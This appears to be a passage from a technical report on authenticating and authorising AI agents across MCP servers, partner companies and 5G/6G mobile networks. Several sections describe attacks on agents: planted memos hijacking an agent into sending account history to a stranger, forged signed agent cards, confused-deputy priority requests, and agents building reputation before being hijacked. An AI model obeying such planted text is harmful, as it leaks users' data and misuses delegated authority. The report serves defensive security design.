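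SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* describes one such failure in the experimental version of tasks in MCP's Python library. The library kept all tasks in one store and didn't check whether the caller was the client that had started a task, so one client could list, read and cancel another's tasks. The developers fixed it by marking each task ID with the session that created it. The July version has no sessions, so a server that adopts it needs to tie tasks to something else, preferably the user's identity.

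### What the final text requires

In a standard, "must" marks a requirement for every conforming server, while "should" allows exceptions. How well each replacement for sessions is protected depends on which word the maintainers chose.

| Replacement | Protection against guessing or tampering | Check on the caller |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | Advice only | Advice only |
| `requestState` | Must, if the contents affect permissions, access to data or what the server does | Should |
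| Task ID | Must be hard to guess, with no minimum length | No specific rule |

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the returned block as if an attacker controlled it, and to reject any block that fails verification. It recommends but does not require including the user's identity, the expiry time and the original request. A server could therefore conform even if it accepted an unaltered block from a different user. The official Python library gives developers a better starting point, because Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes a component that seals every outgoing block and verifies every returning one.

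The rules for tasks are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* allows servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens for stored data and lets a task last indefinitely. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by a researcher at the AI security company Mindgard, reports that the accepted proposal for Tasks required servers to check permission on every task request. The published text omits that requirement but repeats the proposal's three other security points word for word.

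Mindgard thinks this was an oversight. The project's testers had correctly marked the requirement as impossible to test by watching network messages, but they had marked the rule about unguessable IDs the same way, and that rule is still in the text. Mindgard raised the difference with the maintainers.

MCP's general security rules require servers to make sure that no data reaches unauthorised parties. Mindgard reads this as a rule about checking access tokens, not about who owns which task. A careful developer would read it more broadly, but the official instructions for building a Tasks server include no step for checking ownership. Google's sample code for a refund, a short illustration of the kind developers copy, stores the task's status under its ID without recording who requested it.

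### State worth keeping

Some information has to survive between requests, and deleting it can make a system less safe. Suppose B sends M a payment request and the connection breaks before B gets a response. Under the July rules, B must send the call again. Unless M has kept a record of the first payment, it will pay twice.

A long task may require access for longer than one token lasts. If an export takes three hours and access tokens last ten minutes, B needs about 18 of them. Alice could approve each one, or the authorization server could issue a three-hour token, but B usually uses a refresh token to get new access tokens. This is a kind of session, since the server stores Alice's approval and relies on it later. Its advantage over a three-hour access token is that the server can check every ten minutes whether Alice has withdrawn her approval.

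A refresh token is also more useful to a thief than any of the access tokens obtained with it, as the Drift theft showed. The company can bind the refresh token to B's private key, and can also have the server replace it at every use. If an old one is then used again, either B or a thief has a copy it shouldn't have, and the server can cancel the whole series.

Mindgard notes that nothing in the tasks extension ties a task's lifetime to that of the token that started it. If Alice loses her access at 10:20, an export she started at 10:00 may continue, and its result may remain available indefinitely to anyone with the task ID. Cancelling the task may not stop the work, because the server only has to acknowledge the request. M should check Alice's permissions again before any irreversible step and before handing over the result.

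Agents need their context as well. B can't write a coherent report if it forgets each ledger entry as it reads the next. A company can reduce the risk by starting each task with an empty context and passing on only what the task needs, such as last quarter's template. Alice may then have to repeat preferences she has already explained.

Security rules provide the clearest reason to keep state. The Agent Access Model reduces B's permissions based on what B has read, so B would regain the lost permissions if the enforcement points kept no record of its reading.

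### Ending access early

Expiry is the simplest way to end access. Alice's token stops working at a fixed time, so R needs no updates about her. Revocation signals are faster, but R must receive and store them.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send such news. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for it, for example that someone has revoked a session, that a credential has changed, or that a device no longer meets the company's rules. If Alice moves to another department at 10:03, the process could go like this:

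1. The authorization server withdraws her approval and refuses any further token exchanges or renewals.
2. It writes a short signed message saying that her session is over, and either sends it to R or keeps it until R next asks for messages.
3. R verifies the signature and confirms that it has received the message.
4. R closes the connections that agents have opened for Alice and rejects their remaining tokens.
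5. R remembers the message until the last of those tokens would have expired.

The framework sets no deadline for delivery and doesn't specify how R should respond, so the delay depends on each company's setup. The table assumes that Alice's access ends at a random point in a token's lifetime, that 99% of signals take effect in five seconds, and that R never receives the other 1%.

| Method | Average delay | Longest delay |
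|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no signal | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Five-minute token, no signal | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One-hour token with a signal | about 23 seconds | 1 hour |
| Five-minute token with a signal | about 6 seconds | 5 minutes |

For the one-hour token with a signal, the average is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,800 ≈ 23 seconds. About 18 of those seconds come from the 1% of signals that never arrive. Signals therefore work best alongside short token lifetimes. A company that adopts signals and then lengthens its tokens to reduce renewals brings back the one-hour worst case.

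Both methods start only once someone decides to end access. Twelve days passed between the first known misuse of Drift's tokens and their revocation, and a faster signal would have shortened that by at most an hour or so.

Agents also make it harder to specify what R should revoke. A message about Alice's account would stop every agent that works for her, including a payroll job that nobody suspects. To stop only B, the message has to identify B's session or token in a way that R can match. If B has issued narrower tokens to other agents, R must also recognise that these depend on the token it has just rejected.

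### Whether the risk has gone or moved

The July version almost completely removes the risk of session hijacking. The protocol no longer has sessions, and M now answers each ordinary call in the reply to that call, so the attack on oatpp-mcp would no longer work in the same form. State that used to be hidden is also visible now, which helps anyone who has to approve a request or read a log.

Most of the remaining risk has moved from the protocol's libraries to the developers of individual servers. Before, a fault in one library's session manager affected every server that used it, and one repair could fix them all. Now each developer who creates a handle must check its owner. Some will forget, and others run servers with no login to check against. The change does not affect attacks through an agent's remembered context, such as the one Unit 42 demonstrated.

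Companies will face both sets of problems for a while, because servers can stay on the older version until their developers have replaced session data with handles. Madabhushi describes how to run an old and a new server side by side for clients that still need sessions.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of the change. With the owners' permission, researchers would open two accounts on each of a few hundred servers that have moved to the July version. Using the second account, they would present the first account's handles, `requestState` blocks and task IDs, and count how often the server accepted them. They would run the same test with session identifiers on the servers' older versions. A much lower rate of wrongful acceptance in the July version would mean that the change had removed much of the risk, while a similar rate would mean that a stolen handle is now as useful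 to an attacker as a stolen session identifier was.

The researchers should also revoke the first account's access during a long task, then record how long the server keeps working and whether anyone can still collect the result. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but Alice's company can run it on M with two test accounts and a copied handle.

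## Whom to trust when agents belong to different organisations

Suppose Alice's company hires an outside firm, Quill, to prepare its reports. Agent A and the ledger service R still belong to the company, but agent B now runs on Quill's machines and gets its certificate from Quill's issuer. When B connects, R can read the name in the certificate but has no key to check it with. A, meanwhile, must find the right agent at Quill and then show that it acts for Alice.

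Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the two companies may interpret the same scope differently, and that R can't tell whether a delegation chain put together at Quill is genuine.

One option is federation, in which the two companies' issuers recognise each other. Another is a decentralised system, which gives each agent credentials that anyone can check without a direct arrangement between the companies.

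### Issuers that recognise each other's keys

SPIRE already issues certificates inside each company. SPIFFE's federation standard lets one company check the certificates that another company's SPIRE server has issued:

1. An administrator at Alice's company enters three facts about Quill: the web address where Quill publishes its keys, the method for authenticating that address, and the name of Quill's trust domain, quill.example.
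2. The company's SPIRE server downloads a file from that address. The file, called a bundle, contains the public keys that verify Quill's certificates.
3. The server passes the bundle to R, together with the name quill.example.
4. B connects to R by mutual TLS. R checks B's certificate against Quill's bundle, then looks up in its own rules whether this agent may read ledger 2.
5. The server downloads the bundle again at the interval Quill suggests. If Quill suggests none, the standard recommends five minutes.

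Quill does the same in the other direction, so that B can check R.

The standard forbids merging different companies' bundles. If R pooled all its keys, Quill could issue a certificate in the name of the company's own payroll system, and R would accept it. R therefore uses Quill's keys only for names in quill.example.

Working software for federation already exists. SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* shows how to connect two SPIRE servers, and AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles* documents the same mechanism for a public directory of agents. Both are setup guides, so they don't measure how well federation works between companies that run different software.

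It also proves to R only that the caller is B. To pass on Alice's authority, the company's own authorization server would still have to exchange A's token for one that B can use, as it would for one of the company's own agents. The server could now recognise B by its Quill certificate.

The manual setup becomes a burden as the number of partners grows. A hundred companies that all deal with one another form 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs a setup in both directions.

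### Looking up an unknown issuer

*WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a way to skip the manual setup. R takes the name quill.example from B's certificate, fetches a file from a fixed address on that domain, and uses it to find Quill's current keys. R confirms that it has reached the right site by checking the ordinary web certificate for quill.example. If an administrator has already entered keys for Quill, R must use those and not look any up.

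An impostor can't pass as Quill by writing its name in a certificate, because the lookup returns Quill's real keys and the check fails. But he can register quill-reports.example, publish his own keys there and pass every check. For this reason, the draft has a section called "Discovery Is Not Trust" and leaves R's owner to decide which domains to accept.

The lookup also depends on the domain name system and the companies that issue web certificates. If Quill lets its domain expire and someone else registers it, the new owner can impersonate every Quill agent to any service that relies on the lookup. The draft, a first version from July 2026, reports no implementation.

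### A login provider that vouches for Alice's agent

A's problem is that Quill needs to know about Alice. If Quill already lets the company's staff sign in through their login provider, that provider can vouch for her agent too. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the method, usually called ID-JAG or Cross-App Access. The IETF's OAuth group has adopted the draft.

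1. Alice signs in to A through the login provider, which gives A a signed statement of who she is.
2. A sends the statement back to the provider and asks for a grant addressed to Quill's authorization server.
3. The provider checks that it issued the statement to A, and that the company's administrators allow A to act for Alice at Quill. It then signs a grant that names Alice, A, Quill's server and the permitted scope.
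4. A logs in to Quill's server and presents the grant. The server checks the signature, makes sure that the grant names the program presenting it, and finds Alice's account.
5. Quill's server applies its own rules, which may narrow the scope, and issues an access token. A uses it to call B.

Alice never sees an approval page from Quill. This is convenient when her agent works while she is away, and it gives the company one place to control which agents may reach which outside services. The drawback is that an administrator's policy replaces her own decision.

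ID-JAG works only where the service already trusts the same login provider, so it doesn't help organisations with no existing relationship. B also can't pass the grant along. If it needs exchange rates from a third firm, it must get a new grant from a provider that firm trusts, or use some other method.

The draft also lets a client attach a token that identifies a particular agent, but doesn't define what the login provider should do with it. For chains of agents, this is the point that matters most. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a valid statement about a user with an unrelated agent's token and get a grant that overstates what the agent may do. Until a later document settles this, Quill can rely on the name of the client program but not on the name of the agent behind it.

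In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts a day. If Alice leaves the company just after A gets such a token, the login provider will refuse new grants immediately, but Quill may keep accepting the old token for almost 24 hours. These lifetimes are illustrations rather than recommendations, but they deserve some care because developers often copy examples.

### What a signature on an agent card proves

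Before A can call B, it has to find B. Under A2A, Quill publishes a card for B at a standard address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give B's name, description, version, capabilities, skills and network addresses, but a signature is optional.

Before signing a card, Quill puts the card's fields in a standard order with standard spacing, so that copies with the same content produce the same digest. A does the same before it checks the signature. The developer kits include functions for both steps, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

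A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the card since the key's holder signed it, but not that the key belongs to Quill. The signature can come with the web address of the key that verifies it, so an attacker can write a false card for B, sign it with his own key and include that key's address. If A fetches the key from whatever address the card gives, it will accept the false card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, therefore tells operators to decide in advance which signers they accept, where the keys come from, and what happens when a signer withdraws a key.

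Even when the signature is checked with the right key, the card contains only what Quill chose to write. If it lists "audited quarterly reports" among B's skills, the signature shows that Quill makes the claim, but not that an auditor has checked anything. Otsuka and colleagues likewise object to agent cards in general because no third party confirms which model is behind the agent or whether it behaves as described.

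### The decentralised answer

Supporters of decentralised identity object that in every arrangement so far, an agent's identity belongs to somebody else. If Quill changes its login provider or its web address, or if B moves to another host, partners have to set up trust again. These supporters want B to have an identifier that it keeps through such changes, and evidence about B that any stranger can check.

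A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder controls through a private key. Anyone can look up the name and get a short document with the matching public keys. Some schemes store that document on a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite, and others store it on a website. In the simplest schemes, the name itself encodes the public key. B proves that it owns the identifier by signing a fresh challenge.

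A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder. Suppose an auditing firm checks Quill's reporting agents and signs a credential for B. B stores it and shows it to R. R checks the auditor's signature, checks the auditor's list of revoked credentials, and has B sign a challenge to show that the credential is B's own. The auditor doesn't have to take part or learn that B and R are doing business.

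This could reduce the setup work. If a hundred companies agree to accept credentials from the same five auditors, each company configures five issuers, for a total of 500 setups, compared with the 9,900 needed for federation between every pair.

Selective disclosure lets B show only part of a credential. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (February 2026) applies it to agent cards. In the underlying format, the issuer adds a random number to each field it wants to protect, computes a digest of the two together, and signs the list of digests in place of the fields. B hands over the signed list, plus the values and random numbers for the fields it wants to reveal. R recomputes those digests and checks that they are in the list. Without the random numbers, R could discover a hidden "yes" or "no" by computing the digest of each. Zero-knowledge proofs go further and let B prove, for instance, that it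 holds a valid credential without showing the credential.

Some of this already exists. Otsuka and colleagues mention a product from Indicio that issues verifiable credentials to agents, and an identity specification for MCP that its developers donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The more ambitious designs for agents are mostly still proposals.

### Putting the model's fingerprint in the identity

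A decentralised identifier shows that B holds a key, but Quill could replace the program that uses the key. Ken Huang, Vineeth Sai Narajala and others proposed a remedy in their 2025 zero-trust identity framework for agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it puts a digest of the model's parameters and the software version into the identifier's document. If Quill changes either one, the identity no longer matches.

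But R can't see which program is running at Quill. It has to trust Quill's claim that the digest describes the live agent, or rely on a security chip that measures the program and signs the result, which means trusting the chip's manufacturer. Many agents also use a model hosted by another company, and Quill can't compute a digest of such a model because it doesn't have the parameters.

Like the checksum in Goswami's design, the digest stays the same when a planted memo hijacks the agent. The framework is only a proposal.

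### Trust scores

*Fortifying the Agentic Web*, by Huang and colleagues, adds a record of conduct. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, credentials and a trust score that changes over time:

T = αB + βR + γH + δC

Here B is recent behaviour, R is reputation among other agents, H is past performance, C is compliance with rules, and the four weights add up to 1. The score falls steadily unless new evidence supports it. In the paper's sample rule, an agent may process documents only if its score is above 0.8 and it meets conditions on credentials, hours and clearance.

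An invented example shows a weakness of such a score. If all four parts have equal weight, an established agent with perfect marks for reputation, history and compliance scores 0.81 and passes, even if its recent behaviour has dropped to 0.25. A new agent that behaves perfectly but has no reputation or history scores 0.5 and fails. Other weights would help with one case and make the other worse.

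Recent behaviour is also averaged, so over 100 actions, one theft lowers that part of the score by at most 0.01. An attacker who hijacks B after a year of good work benefits from B's record.

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for the whole architecture. If an attack would succeed with probability ε without defences, and each of k independent layers detects it with probability Pᵢ, then the attack succeeds with probability of at most

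ε × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

If five layers each catch half of all attacks and fail independently, about 3% of attacks get through (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But in this architecture all the layers use the same trust score, so an attacker who keeps the score high may weaken several at once. In the worst case, every layer misses the same attacks and half get through.

The paper offers little evidence from a running system. It gives ranges for speed, such as 10 to 50 milliseconds to verify an identity, without describing a test that produced them. Its most specific result, shown in a small table, is that a compressed method for comparing behaviour takes 3.1 milliseconds instead of 8.2. It mentions tests on prototypes but doesn't present their results.

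### NANDA's registry

NANDA (Networked AI Agents in a Decentralized Architecture) relies more on a directory. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) describes an index where agents that use MCP, A2A or other protocols can find one another. Each entry links to the agent's "AgentFacts", which are verifiable credentials about its identity and skills. Companies, industry groups or certification authorities can sign these credentials.

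On top of this, Wang and colleagues define Zero Trust Agentic Access. Before agent A connects to agent B, each checks the other against the registry. A also checks B's skills, location, safety certificates and reputation. A school's agent, for example, could search the index only for agents that hold a child-safety certificate and don't produce political content.

Wang and colleagues admit that their approach has trouble with "newly seen agents", which have no reputation and little verified information about them. They call for ways to reduce this risk but don't supply one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance framework with four levels of autonomy, which an agent earns by proving trustworthy. A new agent could start at the lowest level, with access to nothing valuable. That would limit the damage it could do, though an attacker could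 still behave well long enough to reach a higher level.

The index has a web interface and a programming interface, so part of NANDA exists. The paper uses a company that automates its sales work as an illustration, and Wang and colleagues report no measurements of the access checks. They write that checking both agents against the registry eliminates spoofing, but this is true only if the registry's records are correct.

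### Trust without assumptions

None of these designs establishes trust without assumptions, so the slogan "never trust, always verify", which Wang and colleagues use, can't be taken literally. R needs a key to verify a signature, and it has to trust some source for the first key. Huang and colleagues list "trust bootstrapping" as a limitation and accept that some initial relationships must exist. Their system is decentralised but includes a "governance agent" that can override the others.

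| Model | What the other company still takes on trust | Built or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE federation | Quill's issuer, the machines that identify B to it, and the address an administrator typed in | Built |
| Trust domain discovery | The domain name system and web certificate issuers, then Quill's issuer | Proposed |
| ID-JAG | The login provider, which can vouch for any of its users | Adopted draft |
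| Signed agent card | The source of the signer's key, and the signer's honesty | Built, but optional |
| Identifiers and verifiable credentials | The auditor or other issuer, and the ledger or website that holds the keys | Standards, with some products for agents |
| Model digest in the identifier | A security chip or Quill's word, and the safety of the approved code | Proposed |
| *Fortifying the Agentic Web* | Credential issuers, registries, the agents that supply ratings, and the governance agent | Proposed, with few measurements |
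| NANDA | The index, the certifiers and the reputation services | Index built, access checks unmeasured |

With a ledger, nobody has to trust a single company not to quietly change B's keys, but the ledger can't show that the auditor did a proper audit. Anyone can create a thousand identifiers in a minute, so an identifier with no credential attached provides almost no information about its holder.

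In all eight models, a valid credential proves who vouched for B, but it doesn't prove that B will behave. This limit is more serious between companies than inside one, because Alice's company can't read B's instructions or logs. It can only restrict what B receives and check what B sends back.

### Who pays, and who can revoke

Every trust model requires trusting some party, so the practical disagreement is about what happens when that trust is misplaced. Suppose agent B reads a planted memo in a ledger and sends the account history to a stranger. The company supplied the ledger, Quill ran B, another company built the underlying AI model, and an auditor certified the resulting system.

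The law doesn't yet clearly establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and they note that the EU's AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Alice's company can still specify who is responsible in its contract with Quill.

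Federation fits well with such contracts because the administrators have to exchange details before any agent connects, so each company knows whom it is dealing with. Two agents that meet through a registry may have no contract at all, and a decentralised identifier may not lead to anyone a court could reach. Huang and colleagues suggest security bonds, which an agent's owner would lose if the agent misbehaved, and insurance with premiums that depend on trust scores. Both could work for small transactions, but the companies would have to agree on who decides whether an agent misbehaved.

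Revocation is easier to specify. Several parties can stop B or A, with quite different effects:

| Who acts | What they withdraw | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's company, at R | B's permission to read ledgers | At B's next request |
| Quill | The renewal of B's certificate | When the current certificate expires |
| Quill | A signing key, which cuts off every agent that depends on it | At the company's next download, about five minutes by default |
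| The company's login provider | A's right to act for Alice at Quill | When Quill's token expires, a day in the ID-JAG example |
| The auditor | B's credential | When R next checks the revocation list |

The first row is the most dependable because it needs no cooperation from anyone else, but it protects only R. If B has turned malicious, Quill's other customers have to find out for themselves or wait for Quill to act, and Quill may be slow to admit a fault it will have to pay for.

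For Alice's report, federation with a contract looks like the best choice, because the two firms know each other and will work together for years. Adding an auditor's credential could help if the company wants outside evidence about B. Decentralised credentials are a better fit when agents meet once and the stakes are low, such as when buying a single exchange rate. A reputation score seems too easy to exploit to be the only basis for access to a ledger, but it might help A choose between two agents with acceptable credentials.

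### A test between companies

An interoperability test could settle part of this. Three organisations that use different vendors' identity software would connect their agents, first by federation and then with verifiable credentials from a common auditor. They would run the same few hundred tasks with each method and record how long the setup took and how many legitimate requests failed.

The testers would then introduce failures and attacks. One organisation would replace its signing keys without warning. Another would revoke an agent in the middle of a task, and the testers would time how long each partner kept accepting it. They would also publish a false agent card with a valid signature from the wrong key, and register a domain that resembles a real partner's. To test the reputation systems, they would run an agent honestly for a thousand tasks, hijack it, and count how many more requests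 it completed before its score fell low enough to block it.

The last part would need lawyers as well as engineers. Each of the three organisations would get only its own logs of a staged theft and would have to name the agent, the company that ran it, and the person whose authority it used. If their accounts agreed, those facts could be used to decide who should pay, under a contract or in court. Otherwise the companies would still disagree about who should pay for that theft, though faster revocation would limit the next loss.

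## AI agents and network functions in mobile networks

Mobile operators had a version of Quill's problem long before AI agents. They buy the parts of their networks from several vendors, and when a customer travels abroad, a foreign operator's software has to request account information from her home operator's software. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the standards body behind 4G and 5G, therefore already has rules for how one program in a network gets access to another. Agents in a mobile network will probably have to work within these rules.

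### How one network function gets access to another

The core of a 5G network is a set of programs called network functions. One tracks phones as they move, another sets up their data sessions, and another sets policy, such as whose traffic gets priority. The functions call one another over HTTP, much as agent B calls R. A directory called the Network Repository Function (NRF) lists the functions and their services, and issues access tokens.

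Suppose the session function needs a policy decision about Alice's phone. Under 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*, the exchange uses OAuth, with a network function in every role:

1. **Registration.** The policy function registers its services with the NRF. It can also list which operations and data each kind of caller may use.
2. **Authentication.** The session function and the NRF authenticate each other, normally by mutual TLS.
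3. **Token request.** The session function sends its identifier, the kind of function it wants to reach and the name of the service. OAuth calls this a client-credentials request, because the program asks on its own authority and no user logs in.
4. **Issue.** The NRF decides whether this caller may use the service. If so, it signs a JWT that names the NRF, the caller, the audience, the service and an expiry time.
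5. **Service request.** The session function and the policy function authenticate each other, and the session function sends its request with the token.
6. **Producer's checks.** The policy function, which 3GPP calls the producer, verifies the signature and the expiry time. It also checks that the token is meant for it and covers the requested service. If the token has narrower limits, such as particular operations, it checks those too.

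Vendors must support this procedure, but each operator decides whether to use it or a fixed list of permissions.

The token's required fields describe network functions and services, and none identifies Alice. This makes sense for a session function, which serves every subscriber, but less sense for an agent that acts for one person at a time.

### Reused tokens and programs in the middle

The session function may store its token and reuse it until it expires. The token's audience can be a single policy function or the whole policy function type. A token for the whole type works at every policy function in the network that meets the token's other limits.

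An outsider who steals a token would also need a valid certificate to connect. A compromised network function already has one, and might be able to use a token that belongs to another function. 3GPP's list of token checks doesn't include comparing the caller named in the token with the certificate on the connection. It does include comparing that name with a separate statement signed by the caller, but both the statement and the comparison are optional.

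The caller's signed statement matters more when a proxy sits between the functions. The proxy can choose a policy function, request the token on the session function's behalf, and keep the token for later requests. It also hides the session function's certificate, so the policy function has to rely on the proxy to identify the caller unless the request includes the signed statement.

In roaming, each operator's NRF authenticates a gateway at the edge of its own network, and the two gateways authenticate each other, so the NRFs authenticate each other only indirectly. 3GPP calls this "transitive trust". When a foreign function uses its token, the home operator's gateway checks that the token names the operator at the other end as the caller's network, so one foreign operator can't easily use a token issued to another. But the home operator still depends on the foreign operator to identify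 which of its functions is making the request.

### The 5G core against the seven tenets

In a late draft of its first zero-trust study, TR 33.894, 3GPP (2023) compared the 5G core with NIST's seven tenets:

| NIST tenet | 3GPP's assessment of the 5G core |
|---|---|
| 1. Protect every resource | Network functions and their services count as resources |
| 2. Secure all communication | TLS and IPsec, another encryption protocol, provide this |
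| 3. Grant access per session | Each TLS connection counts as a session, and tokens can narrow access further |
| 4. Use current facts in decisions | Permissions can change, but behaviour and reported attacks play no part |
| 5. Monitor every asset | Operators have their own tools, but there is no standard security monitoring |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access | Functions check identity and credentials, but not signs of compromise |
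| 7. Collect data to improve security | There is no standard procedure |

The study calls for no further work on the first three tenets, which is a little too lenient. NIST's second tenet is mainly a warning against trusting a program because of its location. 3GPP adopts the part about encryption, says the rest doesn't apply to telecom networks, and accepts "default trust inside a secure domain". Counting a TLS connection as a session also gives little indication of how long access lasts, because a connection can stay open for a long time.

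The gaps in the other tenets all arise because the session function's certificate and registration remain valid even if an attacker takes it over, so other functions continue to answer its requests. The study acknowledges that the attack could then spread through the core. Even so, 3GPP's members could not agree on new binding rules.

Ericsson argues that 3GPP specified many of the ideas behind zero trust in earlier network generations. The table supports this for identity and encryption, but not for behaviour, which is the main concern with a hijacked agent.

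### Cutting off a suspected function

One proposal in 3GPP's *Study on enablers for zero trust security* (TR 33.794, 2025) deals with a compromised function without a new protocol. The operator sets a short token lifetime in advance, "for example several minutes only". If its security team suspects the session function, it has the NRF stop issuing tokens to that function and remove it from the directory. Other functions that subscribe to directory updates are notified of the removal and stop calling it. If the team is sure that the function is under attack, it shuts the function down.

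Existing tokens work until they expire. Suppose the suspected function sends 1,000 requests a second and its token lasts five minutes. If the NRF acts at a random point in the token's life, the function can send another 150,000 requests on average. An operator could avoid this delay by telling the producers directly to refuse the function's requests, which the study also allows.

The study concludes that enforcement needs no new binding rules. It leaves the operator's own security system to decide whether a function is compromised, and describes how the NRF, the proxy or another function could carry out that decision. The members agreed more on logging. Functions should record malformed messages, floods of requests, failed logins, possible replays and unusual sequences of calls.

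These logs would help against a crude attack. They would probably miss an agent that sends correctly formatted requests at a normal rate, but for things its principal never wanted.

### Three places for an agent

According to Omdia (2026), current 6G studies belong to 3GPP's Release 20, and formal standards will follow in Release 21. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* reports that 3GPP advanced two rival approaches at a meeting in May 2026. One would add agents to the core as new network functions that use the existing ones as tools.

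Shuang and Menghan (2026), in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network*, an individual IETF draft by engineers at ZTE and China Telecom, distinguish agents by where they run. The location determines what the operator can verify:

| Where the agent runs | What the operator can check | What is harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| In the operator's core | The agent's certificate and registration | Whether planted text has hijacked it, and whose request it is carrying out |
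| On a phone | The SIM, which identifies the subscription | Which agent on the phone is asking, and whether the subscriber wants this |
| At an outside company | The company's account with the operator | Which of the company's agents is asking, and for which customer |

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Communication Networks*, a white paper from several universities and a research laboratory, that the identity of a device, user or service doesn't identify an agent, because an agent can move between devices, act for different principals and hand work to other agents. The proposals that Shuang and Menghan describe assume that an agent on a phone has its own permanent identifier. The manufacturer or developer could install it in advance, or the network could assign it after an outside server authenticates the agent.

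Shuang and Menghan describe two of the designs under study for agents in the core network. In the first, a planning agent turns a request into steps, and other agents carry them out. A bridge between the agents and the ordinary network functions checks and translates each call. A separate program without a language model audits the plan and turns the agents' decisions into standard requests. The second design puts the agents in their own "AI domain", with one entry point for requests from outside and a translator for calls to the rest of the core.

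A translator is a natural place to check each action, but its value depends on how much freedom the agents have. The operator can list the permitted procedures if agents are limited to those 3GPP has already defined. But if agents can compose new procedures from tools, someone has to decide whether each new sequence is safe.

3GPP has only begun to study the security of these designs. Its *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) was an unapproved draft in February, when 3GPP received a proposal to add AI security as a separate area. The International Telecommunication Union has also started work on security requirements for groups of agents on phones and other terminals, according to ITU-T's *LS/i on SG17 new work item X.sr-taimas* (2026).

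### Asking for a better connection

Suppose Alice is on a train, presenting the quarterly report by video, and an agent on her phone asks the network to give the call priority for half an hour. Solar, Lejkin and colleagues, in *LLM Signaling for Agentic 6G Network Services*, a 2026 paper from Orange and several partners, describe a path that such a request could take. Their own example is a factory worker who directs a robot and needs a reliable video picture of it. For Alice, the steps would be roughly these:

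1. **Authentication.** Her phone has already joined the network with its SIM. It now puts the agent's request into a protected signalling message, the kind phones use to communicate with the core, and adds a label that marks it as an agent request.
2. **Routing.** A function in the core recognises the label and passes the request to a new AI function. The AI function forwards it to a gateway in front of the operator's agents.
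3. **Authorisation.** A guardrail at the gateway checks the request against Alice's rights and the operator's rules. It can refuse the request or ask her to clarify it.
4. **Planning.** An agent interprets the request, looks at the state of the network and chooses an action. Another check decides whether the action is permitted and safe.
5. **Execution.** The network gives the video temporary priority.
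6. **Release.** When the call ends, the network removes the priority.

Solar and colleagues don't specify the calls between functions in the fifth step. Under the 5G rules, the AI function would get a token from the NRF and call the policy function, which would make its usual checks.

Those checks would show that the AI function may change priorities, but not that Alice asked for this change. The request would carry her identity as ordinary data, and the policy function would have to trust the AI function to fill it in correctly. If planted text misled an agent at the planning stage, the AI function could become a confused deputy, using a valid token to request priority for someone else.

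The request could instead carry a signed statement from the routing function that specifies Alice's subscription, the agent, the action and a time limit. The policy function would compare the requested change with that statement and cap the priority traffic in each radio cell. Even a badly misled agent could then do little more than give Alice's own call priority for half an hour. But the statement would not prove that Alice wanted the change, since malware on her phone might be able to send the same message.

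Solar and colleagues add the guardrail because encryption and SIM authentication don't prevent prompt injection. They leave a prototype and measurements to future work. They also point out that phone apps currently can't send these signalling messages, so phone makers would have to add the feature. Long requests would have to travel over the ordinary data connection, because the signalling system isn't designed for large amounts of data.

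An outside company's agent would reach the network by a different route. If the company that runs Alice's video service asked for the priority, the operator would authenticate the company as a business partner and check what its contract allows. The operator would then need evidence that Alice is the company's customer and has agreed to the change, the same evidence R needs from Quill.

### A trust score that changes with the context

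In *Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks*, Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki (2026) use a score to address functions that are valid but compromised. They apply it to the radio network, where software increasingly configures and repairs itself. Each function gets a separate score for each context, such as one of its interfaces or the machine it runs on. The score is a weighted average, from 0 to 1, of security measurements such as the share of patched systems and the number of recent incidents.

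Scoring each interface separately lets the operator limit its response. If a radio function's configuration service looks suspicious but its other interfaces don't, the operator can restrict that service and keep the radio running. With a single score for the whole function, the operator would have to either ignore the problem or disconnect customers.

The function passes if its score is at or above a threshold. The threshold rises one step if both the current score and the past average are above it, and falls one step if both are below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the step is 0.05, and a function has scored 0.60 for some time. After four rounds, the threshold has dropped to 0.60 and the function passes, even though its score has not improved.

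Cho and colleagues defend the lower threshold as a way to keep a critical function running during repairs. That can be the right choice for a radio mast that carries emergency calls. But their formula applies the same rule to every function, so an operator would need to add a minimum threshold or require a person to approve each reduction. The system also treats a sharp drop in a score as a probable error and evaluates it again before acting. This prevents false alarms, but it could also give an attacker extra time.

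The paper proposes a framework but reports no measurements. Cho and colleagues suggest testing the framework on a live or simulated radio network, including under an attack that floods a radio function with signalling messages.

### SIM cards and decentralised credentials

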